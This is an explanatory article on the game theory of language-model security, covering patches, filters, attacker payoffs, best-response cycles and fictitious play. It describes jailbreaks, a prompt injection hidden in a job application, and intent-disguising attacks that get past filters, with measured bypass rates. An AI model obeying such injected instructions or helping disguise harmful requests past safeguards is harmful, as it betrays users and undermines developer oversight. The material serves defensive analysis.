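# Game theory of attackers who adapt to patched defences, and of randomised defence, in language-model security

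## Patches, attackers and the basic ideas of game theory

A language model is a computer program that reads text and writes text in reply. Companies run these models as public services, in which a user types a request, called a prompt, and the model answers. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with a cyberattack, and add other safeguards. Some users try to get past these protections. When a developer learns of a method that works, it changes something to stop that method, and the attacker may then look for another. The model's security therefore depends on how each side responds to the other. Game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can be used to analyse such contests. One of its oldest results is that a player can sometimes do better by choosing at random than by always making the same choice,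 which is relevant to how a developer should use its defences.

### Defences and attacks

Developers first train the model to decline harmful requests. They then add filters, which are separate classifiers that block prompts or answers they label as harmful. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) sorts defences by whether they act on the input, inside the model, or on the output. A filter on the input or output usually replaces the answer with a refusal message. A defence inside the model changes how the model writes, so an observer may find it hard to tell whether the defence has detected anything.

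Many models can also use tools to send e-mail, run code or search private files. Developers can limit those permissions to reduce the damage a misled model can do. They can also act against users. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, lists bans, identity checks and query limits among the possible measures. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company trained the model so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Developers generally combine several of these measures. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), about a model the company had released that June, describes a set of mechanisms that together make the model very difficult to misuse, though none is a perfect defence alone.

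A jailbreak, one of the two kinds of attack that matter most, is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. The attacker is the person typing. Narrow jailbreaks unlock one specific behaviour, while those Anthropic calls universal unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour.

A prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in text that the model reads, meant to make it act against its user or developer. It usually comes from a third party, and the user is often the victim. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains a concealed instruction to approve the candidate. (Usage varies. NIST also speaks of "direct" prompt injection when the user is the attacker.)

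David C's title draws a comparison with an older attack on databases, in which text that a visitor enters on a web page runs as a command. Programmers can properly fix that problem by writing the query so that the database engine treats the visitor's text as data, whatever it contains. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that no such fix can be applied to current language models. A model predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, and nothing in that process separates the developer's instructions from a stranger's document.

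### What a patch does and does not close

A patch is any change that stops a known attack. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, mention that patches may be made to filters, safety training, controls on what the model retrieves, tool permissions and the logic of the surrounding application. In their model, if X is the set of attacks that an attacker could currently try and D is the set that the defence is effective against, the attacks still open are those in X but outside D. A patch should move the reported attack into D, but the number of related attacks that move with it varies, and a later update can undo the patch. OpenAI guards against this by testing new models on jailbreaks that it found in earlier rounds.

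A patch to Fable 5 shows what a developer can typically promise. In June 2026 Anthropic learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies to the reported technique, and we can infer little from it about similar ones.

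Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, measured how far the effects of patches extend beyond the prompts they were made to fix. They collected 400 cases in which one of eight open models had actually given harmful help, 50 for each model, and tested patches on four of the models. For each case, another model wrote 19 variants of the harmful prompt, such as paraphrases, translations and versions with altered punctuation or spelling. It also wrote ten harmless prompts that resembled the original in structure or vocabulary. All the patches adjusted the patched model's internal activity as it ran to push it towards refusal.

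Before patching, the four models refused 18% to 40% of the harmful prompts, counting originals and variants together. Afterwards they refused 58.5% to 95.6%, depending on the model and the method. Even at 90% refusal, two wordings in twenty still work on average, and an attacker needs only one. One method brought Google's small Gemma model to 87% refusal of harmful prompts, but the model then answered only 28% of the harmless neighbours, down from 99%. Another method reached 88% on the same model and kept 87% of the harmless answers, so the side effects depend a good deal on the technique. The experiment covered small models and one family of patches, and a retrained model or a new filter might generalise better. But the variants came from a fixed recipe, and an adaptive attacker, who changes method in response to the defence, would probably find more of the remaining gaps.

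The gaps exist because people can express the same request in a practically unlimited number of ways, and a developer who trains a model or a filter on examples has to hope that it treats unseen wordings like the seen ones. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases because there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack". Limits on tools are more reliable against rewording. If a model that reads e-mail from strangers has no access to privileged tools, no wording of an e-mail can make it use them. This also makes the model less useful, since it can no longer do jobs that require those tools for its owner.

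### Players, payoffs and strategies

A game in the mathematical sense has players, a set of choices for each player, and payoffs. Each player tries to maximise their own payoff, a number that depends on everyone's choices. For example, suppose a defender has two filters, A and B, but can run only one on each request, and an attacker has two attacks. The table gives the probability that each attack succeeds against each filter.

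| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Attack 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Filters A and B are each weak against a different attack. Attack 1 gets past filter A with probability 0.1, and attack 2 does so with probability 0.8. Against filter B, attack 1 succeeds with probability 0.7 and attack 2 with probability 0.2.

The numbers are invented, though filters do differ in this way. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested safeguards on 100 harmful requests under several classes of attack. One safeguard, a filter that measures how improbable a text looks, blocked every prompt of one class and none of another. On the open model Vicuna, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity) caught 89% of harmful requests that the user stated plainly, where the filter caught none, but only 22% of the class that the filter blocked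 completely.

These measurements fit the example less well in two ways. Vicuna itself refused most of the plain requests, so it mattered little that the filter missed them. These requests succeeded 7% of the time with the filter and 3% with the probe. Also, a guard model trained to classify prompts and answers blocked 96% to 98% of attempts in all three classes. A defender who can run that guard on every request has little reason to choose between two weaker filters. But the guard's lead varied with the attack. Under the main attack that Alotaibi and Ahmed used, 3% of attempts got past it, compared with 19% under a second family of attacks.

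The assumption that a defender runs only one filter per request suits filters that need a lot of computing, or whose false alarms would add up to more than a service can tolerate. Anthropic reports that the first generation of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters around its models, increased computing by 23.7%, and the next generation by only about 1%. A developer can easily run several filters at the lower figure. By contrast, the guard model in Alotaibi and Ahmed's test had eight billion parameters, more than the seven-billion-parameter model it protected. False refusals also accumulated in their test, reaching a rate of 0.83 when all seven safeguards ran together.

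A pure strategy is a fixed choice made without randomness, such as running filter A on every request. A mixed strategy is a choice drawn at random with set probabilities, and the draw is the particular defence that comes up on one occasion. Write x(i) for the probability that the attacker uses attack i, y(j) for the probability that the defender uses filter j, and M(i, j) for the entry in the table. The expected attack success rate is then

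S(x, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ x(i) · M(i, j) · y(j).

The attacker's overall probability of success is the sum of the table's entries, each multiplied by the probability that its row and column are chosen together. For example, if the attacker tosses a fair coin to choose between the two attacks and the defender always runs filter A, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45.

A best response is the choice that does best against a given choice by the other side. Against a defender who always runs filter A, the attacker's best response is attack 2, with a payoff of 0.8. The coin toss does worse because it averages 0.8 with a smaller payoff. By the same reasoning, some pure strategy always does at least as well as any mixture against an opponent whose probabilities are known and fixed. Randomness can therefore help a player only when the opponent is going to respond.

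In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. The example is zero-sum if the attacker's payoff is S and the defender's is −S. These payoffs leave out the harmless requests that a filter refuses and the cost of running it, which a real developer cares about, but they make the mathematics much simpler.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone. In the zero-sum case the pair (x, y) is an equilibrium if

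S(x′, y) ≤ S(x, y) ≤ S(x, y′)

for every other attacker strategy x′ and every other defender strategy y′. The left inequality means that the attacker cannot raise the success rate by switching, and the right one that the defender cannot lower it.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game between two players with finitely many choices has a definite result under best play. His minimax theorem reads

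min over y of [max over x of S(x, y)] = max over x of [min over y of S(x, y)] = v.

On the left, the defender chooses probabilities first, and the attacker, knowing them, picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the attacker chooses first and the defender replies. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the left side is at least as large as the right in any game. Von Neumann showed that the two sides are equal once both players may use mixed strategies, and their common value v is called the value of the game. The defender has a mixture that keeps the expected success rate at or below v whatever the attacker does, and the attacker has one that keeps it at or above v whatever the defender does. These two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium.

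The theorem requires finite lists of choices, and some games with infinitely many choices have no value. Majumdar and Chavan point out that a fixed vocabulary allows only finitely many texts of limited length, so the condition holds in principle for prompts. But nobody could fill in a table with a row for every possible prompt, so a modeller has to group prompts into classes and give each class a single success rate, as the two rows of the example do. An entry of 0.1 may then mean that a filter stops most wordings of an attack but misses a few, which is close to what Canesse and colleagues observed after patching.

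### What a defender can reveal

In the minimax formula, the attacker knows the defender's probability of using each defence but not which one has been randomly selected. Arguments about secrecy in security often fail to distinguish between which defences exist, how often the defender uses each, and which one is in use now.

Developers often publish which defences exist. Anthropic has described at length which kinds of cybersecurity requests Fable 5's classifiers should block or allow, and it lists access controls, safety training and offline monitoring as further layers. NIST says that withholding information from the public may make attacks harder, but cautions that such restrictions can also limit legitimate uses. In the running example, an attacker who knows which defences exist knows only the table.

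Suppose the attacker also learns that the defender runs filter A on 70% of requests. The attacker can then calculate which attack does better on average, but still cannot tell which filter will check the next request. An attacker who also knows the result of each draw sends attack 2 when filter A is running and attack 1 when filter B is, and succeeds with probability 0.8 or 0.7. A service's replies may give clues to the draw. For example, a user of Fable 5 receives a notice when the classifiers block a request. Pfister and colleagues model attackers who use each reply to improve the next attempt.

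A defender who picks a filter at random can let the probabilities become public and still keep the choice of filter secret. If the defender always runs the same filter, that filter has probability one and the others zero, so anyone who knows the probabilities also knows which filter will run.

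## What the defender and the attacker each want

The payoffs in the two-filter example left out the defender's wrong refusals and running costs. They also left out what an attacker may lose, such as weeks spent looking for a jailbreak, a closed account, or the effort put into getting an answer of little use. Adding these terms changes which defences are worth running and which attacks are worth trying.

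### The defender's payoff

Let m be the share of requests that come from attackers, S the attack success rate, and H the average harm from a success. Let f be the share of harmless requests that the defence refuses, F the cost of one such refusal, and K the cost of running the defence on one request. Then, per request,

defender's payoff = −m·H·S − (1 − m)·F·f − K.

Developers can measure f and K fairly well. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on the newer generation of Anthropic's filters, reports that the production system refuses 0.05% of requests. Some of those refusals are presumably correct, so the rate of wrong ones should be lower. H is much harder to estimate, because successful attacks can produce anything from a rude poem to help with a weapon, and the worst cases are rare.

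### Security and usability in one objective

Pfister and colleagues combine security and usability in a single objective for the developer,

V = (1 − λ)Q + λR.

Q stands for security, R for usefulness to legitimate users, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. A session is a series of requests by one person. Q is measured by the attacker failure rate, the share of attackers who end a session without a single success. R is measured by the session completion rate, the share of legitimate sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. Counting by session makes small error rates look larger. If a filter refuses 1% of harmless requests, independently of one another, about 18% of twenty-request sessions will contain a refusal.

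Blocking every request gives Q = 1 and R = 0, so V = 1 − λ. With no defence, and attackers who always succeed, V = λ. A defence is worth having only if its V is higher than both of these. As an invented example, a mild defence might have Q = 0.80 and R = 0.95, and a strict one Q = 0.95 and R = 0.70. The strict defence has the higher V when λ is below 0.375, and the mild one does when λ is above it.

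A developer can work out λ from the costs above, counted by session. The expected loss is m·H·(1 − Q) + (1 − m)·F·(1 − R), and minimising it is the same as maximising V with

λ = (1 − m)F / [mH + (1 − m)F].

If one session in a thousand belongs to an attacker, and a successful attacker does about a thousand times as much harm as a blocked legitimate session, λ is about 0.5. Small errors in m or H can change λ a lot, and developers know neither number precisely.

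Pfister and colleagues leave running costs and differences in severity as extensions. They also found that the completion rate misses some of the harm to users. Putting defensive instructions in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) made answers shorter and changed their content, even where the model refused nothing. The rate also depends heavily on whose requests the developer counts. For most of the defences they tested, it differed a lot between ordinary prompts and harmless prompts they had written to look suspicious.

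### The attacker's payoff

Let W be the worth of a full-quality answer to the attacker, and u the share of that worth that a jailbroken answer keeps. Let E be the effort per attempt, b the probability that an attempt leads to a ban, and B the cost of the ban. Then, per attempt,

attacker's payoff = W·u·S − E − b·B.

Much of E comes from searching for a method that works. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars an attacker should expect to spend before finding a universal jailbreak for a given domain of harm. The estimate depends on the price of a test query, how common working jailbreaks are among the candidates, and how cleverly the attacker spends. A careful attacker runs a cheap screen on each candidate and pays for full tests only of those that look promising.

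An attacker can reuse a jailbreak, so the search cost per use depends on how long the jailbreak keeps working. A jailbreak that costs $1,000 to find adds $10 to the cost of each use if it is used 100 times, but $200 if the developer patches it after five uses. A patch can therefore deter some attackers even though others could find a replacement.

How many attackers a defence deters depends on how much time they are willing to put in. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) represents this as a distribution over the time novices will put into a misuse attempt, where novices are people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A second curve relates the time someone spends evading the safeguards to the number of harmful requests they get answered. With both curves, a developer can estimate how many novices would give up before getting enough answers to be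 dangerous.

Bans raise the success rate that an attacker needs. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, give the condition for a game in which a success earns G, a failure costs L, and each attempt costs O. Attacking pays only if

S > (O + L) / (G + L).

If G is 100, L is 4 and O is 1, the attacker needs a success rate of about 5%. Raising L to 50, perhaps by tying accounts to verified identities, increases the required rate to 34%. Samsinger and colleagues thought penalties were negligible in practice, and that a rational attacker would therefore attack given even a slight chance of success. That is probably still true where a banned user can open a new account in minutes.

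### When the game is zero-sum

These two payoffs are not opposites, because a wrong refusal hurts the defender without helping the attacker. But some games that are not zero-sum still lead both players to the same choices as a zero-sum game. In the running example, attacks 1 and 2 succeed against filter B with probabilities 0.7 and 0.2. Suppose that filter B's wrong refusals add 0.1 to the developer's loss, in units where a successful attack adds 1. The developer's expected losses under filter B are then 0.8 and 0.3. The gap between the two attacks is still 0.5, so an attacker who wants successes and one who wants to maximise the developer's total loss would choose the same attack. We can therefore add the loss from refusals to the table and solve it as a zero-sum game.

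*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) proves that the defender gets the same payoff in every equilibrium of its model. The attacker chooses a pattern of behaviour v, earns a reward R(v), and loses c if the defender classifies the pattern as an attack. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, and also loses from false alarms on normal users. Normal users do not respond to the defence, so the false-alarm loss depends only on the defender's choice and cannot affect which attack is best. The attacker's payoff can differ between equilibria because it does not include the false-alarm loss.

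False alarms also help attackers hide. In equilibrium, the defender flags some patterns only some of the time, and the attacker uses each of these in proportion to how common it is among normal users. At that frequency, the defender's gain from catching attackers by flagging a pattern equals its loss from false alarms. The larger the loss from a false alarm relative to c, the more often the attacker can use these patterns.

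The proof assumes that the attacker keeps the reward even if the defender detects the attack, and that a detected attacker loses a fixed amount, which the defender gains. These assumptions fit a ban that follows a review of old conversations, since the attacker already has the answers. Dritsoula and colleagues note that they do not fit a spam filter that removes a message before anyone reads it. The same is true of a filter that withholds a model's answer, so the zero-sum simplification needs a different justification there. If every success is worth the same W to the attacker and does the same harm H to the defender, the payoffs W·S and −H·S are proportional, and rescaling one of them makes the game zero-sum.

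The zero-sum simplification fails when some attacks take more effort than others. Against filter A, attack 1 succeeds with probability 0.1 and attack 2 with probability 0.8. Suppose attack 2 takes extra effort that the attacker values at 0.75 of a success. Its net value is then 0.05, so the attacker prefers attack 1. A developer who assumed a zero-sum game would expect a success rate of 0.8 but face one of 0.1. The developer is still safe, because a strategy that limits the harm from the most damaging attacks also limits the harm from any others. But it may adopt more protection than it needs, which uses extra computing or causes more wrong refusals.

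### When defending costs more than it saves

Samsinger and colleagues use their game to ask whether a defence is worth having. They studied image classifiers, which attackers can fool with tiny changes to a picture. Developers can train a classifier to resist such changes, but it then makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures. In one well-known case, this training lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%.

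Write Δacc for the accuracy that the hardened classifier loses on ordinary pictures and Δrob for what it gains on attacked ones. If a fraction ρ of all pictures are attacks, hardening gains ρ·Δrob and loses (1 − ρ)·Δacc. It is worthwhile only if

ρ > Δacc / (Δacc + Δrob).

For the classifier above, the threshold was about 17%, and for another set of published defences it was about 10%. In most applications attackers control a far smaller share of the pictures, so a rational developer would often leave the classifier undefended, even knowing that attacks would come.

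This result assumes that a mistake on an attacked input does no more harm than one on an ordinary input, which is rarely true for language models. If an error on an attack is h times as harmful, h·Δrob replaces Δrob in the formula. With h = 1,000, the 17% threshold falls to about 0.02%, or one input in 5,000. A developer can therefore justify a defence against very rare attackers when requests could lead to serious harm. For mild violations, such as insulting jokes, wrong refusals may well do more harm than the attacks.

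### A game of disguised requests

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, apply these ideas to jailbreaks. Each attack has a hidden intent i, which occurs with probability p(i). The attacker disguises it with a combination s of k skills, where a skill is a way of presenting a request, such as metaphor. From these the attacker writes a prompt x, and the language model gives an answer y. The defender's filter D reads the prompt and the answer but not the intent, and returns 1 to block the exchange or 0 to allow it. The attacker's payoff is

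w(i) · u(i, y) · (1 − D(x, y)),

where w(i) is the importance of the intent and u(i, y) is how well the answer serves it. The defender tries to minimise the same quantity, so the game is zero-sum. In the basic version Wu and colleagues fold w into the probabilities and set u to 1, so that every answer that gets past the filter is fully useful.

The defender has a budget c of effort to divide among pairs of an intent and a combination. The budget stands for training costs, computing, delay and lost usefulness, so wrong refusals and running costs enter as a limit on the defence and not as part of the payoff. If r(i, s) is the effort spent on a pair, the probability of detecting that pair is

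a(i, s) = min{1, Σₜ T(t→s) · r(i, t)},

where T(t→s) is the protection against combination s that comes from a unit of effort on combination t. In the simplest case nothing transfers. Effort on a pair then protects only that pair, and one unit is enough to detect it every time.

The attacker's best response is to use, for each intent, the combination that the defender is least likely to detect. Extra effort on any other combination achieves nothing, so the defender should spread its effort on an intent evenly over all n combinations. Each unit spent this way raises the detection rate for the intent by 1/n and lowers the attacker's overall success rate by p(i)/n. That reduction is largest for the most likely intent, so the defender spends the whole budget there. As long as c is no larger than n, the value of the game is

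J* = 1 − (c/n) · max p(i).

*Concealment of Intent* (Wu, Umrawal and Varshney, 2025), an earlier version of the work, used the sum of p(i)² instead of the largest p(i). The two formulas give the same value when all intents are equally likely, which is also the worst case for the defender.

Suppose there are 20 equally likely intents, 20 skills, and a defender's budget of 10. With one skill per attack, there are 20 combinations, and the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − (10/20) × (1/20) = 0.975. With two skills, there are 190 combinations, and the probability rises to about 0.997. It rises because the budget covers 2.5% of the 400 pairs of intent and combination in the first game, but only about 0.26% of the 3,800 pairs in the second. To reduce the attacker's success rate to 50%, the defender would need a budget of 200 in the first game and 1,900 in the second.

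Wu and colleagues also attacked real models behind a filter. They counted an answer as a success if it passed the filter and another model rated it at least slightly helpful to the hidden intent. Against GPT-3.5, the success rate rose from 0.20 with two skills to choose from to 0.31 with five and 0.45 with ten. Using the skills in pairs raised it only to 0.50, although ten skills make 45 pairs. More disguises did help the attacker, as the theory predicts. But GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the experiment cannot confirm the values near 1 because nobody has measured c for a real filter.

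### Transfer, usefulness and search

A patch that protected only the exact combination it was made for would be unusually poor. Canesse and colleagues found that patches to small models also stopped many rewordings of the original prompt. Even a little transfer of this kind changes the result. Suppose that effort on one combination gives a tenth as much protection against every other combination for the same intent. In the example, the attacker's success rate falls to about 0.93 with one skill and 0.95 with two. Further skills cannot raise it above 0.95, because the transferred protection also covers new combinations. With a budget of 100, this ceiling drops to 0.5, whereas without transfer an attacker who uses pairs would still have a success rate of 0.97.

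Wu and colleagues allow transfer in a more realistic version of the game, but they cap the total protection any one combination can receive. They also assume that the defender sees only unreliable signs of the intent, which become less informative as k grows. They prove that returns to the defence budget diminish. The cap is meant to rule out a defence that covers everything at once, but it does not limit how many combinations one repair can protect, so a repair that worked against every disguise would satisfy it. A filter that recognised harmful content in the answer, however the user had asked for it, might come close to being such a repair.

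The realistic version also drops the assumption that answers stay fully useful, and multiplies usefulness by a factor g(k) that falls towards zero as the attacker adds skills. Because the success rate can't exceed 1, adding skills must eventually lose the attacker more than it gains, so the best k is finite. In the example without transfer, a second skill raises the success rate by only about 2%. If it reduces the answer's usefulness by more than about 2.2%, the attacker should stop at one.

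Estimates of how much accuracy a model loses when jailbroken have changed quickly. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then jailbroke the models. Accuracy fell by up to 92%, depending on the attack. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless biology questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its normal score on average, but Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost only 7.7%. Opus lost about 2% under the strongest attack, which got past Anthropic's filters in 92% to 100% of attempts on the protected models. It is therefore nearly right to assume that the best attacks leave a capable model fully useful to the attacker, at least for single questions.

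Losses may be larger on longer tasks. Zhu and colleagues saw larger losses on questions that needed more reasoning, and an average loss of 40% in a preliminary test in which the model worked as an agent. Small losses can also compound. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), on the first generation of Anthropic's filters, illustrates this with a project in which many steps must succeed in a row. Each step succeeds with probability 0.95 if the model gives full detail and 0.5 if it gives half. The best human tester had a 60% chance of full detail and a 40% chance of half, which averages to 0.77 per step. Over 50 steps, the project becomes about 100,000 times less likely to succeed than with an unprotected model. This figure is probably far too favourable to the defender, because the calculation allows the attacker only one try at each step. Wu and colleagues point out that attackers can ask repeatedly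 and combine the useful parts of several answers.

In both versions of the game, the attacker also finds the weakest combination without spending anything on the search. In their experiments, Wu and colleagues sent five test prompts for each combination. At that rate, testing 20 single skills would take 100 prompts per intent and testing 190 pairs would take 950, for a gain of about two percentage points in the example. Each prompt costs money and risks a ban, and the defender may try to mislead the search. An attacker who already has a working method therefore has little reason to look for a better one until the developer patches the current one.

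## How an attacker moves when one weakness is closed

After a patch, an attacker has to find another method or give up. If the attacker finds one, the developer has something new to patch. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) describes jailbreak defence as an iterative "cat-and-mouse" game. In the simplest model of such a game, each side plays a best response to the other's latest move.

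### A cycle of best responses

Suppose the defender in the running example is using filter B. The attacker's best response is attack 1, which succeeds with probability 0.7. The defender moves to filter A, and the success rate drops to 0.1. The attacker then switches to attack 2, which raises it to 0.8. The defender goes back to filter B, which lowers it to 0.2, and the attacker returns to attack 1. They will repeat these four moves for as long as each side plays its best response to the other's last move.

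The attacker and defender could stop only at an entry that is both the highest in its column, so the attacker has no reason to move, and the lowest in its row, so the defender has none. Such an entry is a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, and this table doesn't have one. In any game with finitely many choices and no such entry, alternating best responses must eventually return to an earlier position.

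*Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) examines how common these cycles are across many games. Best responses failed to settle more often when the two players' payoffs were more opposed. As the number of choices grew, cycles became the usual outcome unless the players' interests were strongly aligned. Attackers and defenders of language models have opposed interests and many choices, so we should expect cycles there too, although a single defence that does well against every attack would end them.

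### How speed affects the success rate

The average success rate over the cycle depends on how quickly each side reacts. Let a be the number of days the attacker takes to switch attacks after a new filter appears, and d the number of days the defender takes to switch filters after a new attack appears. One full cycle then contains two periods of length a, when the attacker is still using an outdated attack and succeeds with probability 0.1 or 0.2. It also contains two periods of length d, when the defender is using an outdated filter and the attacker succeeds with probability 0.8 or 0.7. If attempts arrive at a steady rate, the average is

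[a(0.1 + 0.2) + d(0.8 + 0.7)] / [2(a + d)] = (0.15a + 0.75d) / (a + d).

If the attacker adapts in one day and the defender in nine, the average is 6.9/10 = 0.69. If both take equally long, it is 0.45. Only the ratio of the two delays, d to a, matters, so either doubling the attacker's delay or halving the defender's would lower 0.69 to 0.64.

A defender who simply left filter B running would face a success rate of 0.7, so changing filters every ten days lowers the average by only 0.01. If the defender takes more than eleven times as long as the attacker to react, patching is worse than leaving B running, because the defender then spends half the time on filter A, which has the worse weakness. A defender who reacts faster than the attacker can get the average below 0.45, and as low as 0.15 with instant reactions. A random mix of the two filters would hold it at 0.45 however fast the attacker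 was.

The calculation assumes that the attacker keeps sending the outdated attack until a new one is ready. An attacker could instead stop for that day, losing few successes and reducing the risk of a ban.

### The iterated weakest link

The cycle occurs because the defender has to reopen one weakness to close the other. But many patches can stay in place together. For instance, a developer can leave a tool permission removed while fixing something else. When patches accumulate, the attacker works through a shrinking list of routes, starting with the easiest. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models this for computer security in general.

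In one model, a defender protects an asset against n threats and can buy one defence for each. The defender knows what the defences cost, including whether buying one makes another cheaper or more expensive, but can only estimate what each attack would cost the attacker. It ranks the threats by these estimates, which differ from the true costs by random amounts. A parameter σ sets how large the differences tend to be. The attacker knows the true costs. In each round, the defender chooses which threats to protect against, and the attacker uses the cheapest one left open if attacking is profitable.

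In Böhme and Moore's example, an asset worth $1 million earns 5% and loses $25,000 when an attack succeeds. The asset faces 25 threats. The cheapest is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, and each further threat costs $1,000 more. The table compares a defender who has one chance to invest with a defender who can add defences in later rounds.

| Uncertainty σ | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
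| One chance: defences bought | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| One chance: rounds with an attack | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
| One chance: return on security spending | 51.5% | 31.2% | – | – |
| Repeated: defences bought at the start | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Repeated: rounds with an attack | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |
| Repeated: return on security spending | 51.5% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 18.9% |

Without uncertainty, eleven defences close every route that costs the attacker up to $25,000, and nobody attacks. With a little uncertainty, a defender who can invest only once buys an extra defence as insurance. With a lot, this defender buys none, because it can't tell which ones would matter. A defender who can invest later starts with fewer defences and learns from attacks which others it needs. At an uncertainty of σ = 1, it is attacked in 6.1% of rounds instead of 2.4%, but its return on security spending is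 much higher because it wastes less on defences against threats that nobody would have used.

Suppose a developer suspects ten weaknesses, only one of which is practical for an attacker to use, and doesn't know which. Each repair costs c, and an attack does harm h before the developer can respond. Repairing all ten in advance costs 10c, while waiting for the attack and then repairing the one weakness costs h + c. Waiting therefore costs less if h is less than 9c.

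The same reasoning gives less support for waiting when h is large. An attack in Böhme and Moore's case costs 2.5% of the asset's value, whereas the worst misuse of a language model could do thousands of times as much harm as a repair costs. They also note that they count only the defender's private losses. Much of the harm from misuse would fall on other people, so waiting may suit the developer but harm the public. Böhme and Moore also find that, under moderate uncertainty, large investments that cannot be recovered increase the number of defences a defender should buy at the start, even if it can invest again later.

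The main real-world example is British payment cards. When banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected. Criminals then used cloned cards at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection, and made more purchases in which the seller never saw the card. The banks had underestimated how quickly criminals would move to other weaknesses, and losses from these purchases rose much higher than they had forecast. Many banks later introduced PIN readers for online payments.

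For language models, a single defence probably does not close a threat completely, and the list of threats is unlikely to stay the same. In tests by Canesse and colleagues, some reworded attacks still worked on small models after they were patched. Attackers can also invent methods that nobody had listed. The defender must notice an attack to learn from it. If someone gets a harmful answer in a private conversation, the developer may learn nothing unless its monitoring detects the exchange.

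### Fictitious play

In the filter cycle, the defender reacts only to the latest attack. A developer with good records could instead choose the filter that would have done best against all past attacks. If the attacker also chooses the attack that would have done best against all past filters, the process is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1949 as a way to compute the solution of a game.

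In the running example, the defender picks filter A if attack 1 has been more common so far, and filter B if attack 2 has. The attacker picks attack 1 while filter A's share of past rounds is below 5/12, or about 42%, and attack 2 when it is above. Suppose they start with filter B and attack 1, choose at the same time in each round, and keep their last choice when there is a tie. The defender then uses filter B for 1 round, A for 4, B for 12, A for 14, B for 28, A for 26 and B for 44. Neither side ever settles on one choice, but the share of rounds with filter A varies less and less. The table gives that share at several points just before the defender changes filters.

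| Rounds played | Share with filter A | Lower bound on the value | Upper bound on the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 0.400 | 0.680 |
| 17 | 24% | 0.429 | 0.559 |
| 31 | 58% | 0.442 | 0.548 |
| 59 | 31% | 0.444 | 0.517 |
| 129 | 34% | 0.447 | 0.495 |

We get the upper bound by treating the defender's past choices as a mixed strategy and calculating how often the best attack would succeed against it. We get the lower bound by treating the attacker's past choices as a mixed strategy and calculating how often it would succeed against the best filter. The value of the game lies between the two bounds, and here it is 0.45.

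Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that both bounds approach the value in every zero-sum game with finitely many choices, whether the players move at the same time or in turn. Robinson noticed that the bounds seemed to converge faster in numerical examples when the players took turns.

The proof is by induction on the size of the table. Let G be the gap between the upper and lower bounds, multiplied by the number of rounds played, t. Choose a small number ε, and divide play into blocks of T rounds. If some attack or filter is never a best response during a block, the players are in effect playing a smaller game in that block. The theorem holds for smaller games by the induction hypothesis, so G grows by less than εT/2 over the block if T is large enough.

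In the other case, every attack and every filter is a best response at some point in the block. Their cumulative scores must then be close together, because no score can change in one round by more than c, the largest entry in the table. Robinson shows that G is at most 4cT at the end of such a block, whatever happened before it. The two cases together imply that G is never more than about 4cT + εt/2. After enough rounds this is less than εt, so the gap, G/t, is less than ε.

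The theorem is about averages and doesn't make the defender safe in any particular round. Over the 129 rounds in the table, attacks succeed 48% of the time, which is close to the game's value. But the defender's rule is deterministic, so an attacker who knew it and the past attacks could predict each filter and succeed with probability 0.7 or 0.8 every time. To get the protection the averages suggest, the defender would have to draw a filter at random, using the averages as probabilities.

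### How fast the averages converge

Convergence can also take a very long time. In the example, the gap falls from 0.106 after 31 rounds to 0.048 after 129, so about four times as many rounds cut it roughly in half. This fits a gap that shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/2), the rate Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 for every zero-sum game. For a game with ten choices on each side, Robinson's argument guarantees a rate of only t^(−1/18), and halving the gap at that rate could take 262,144 times as many rounds.

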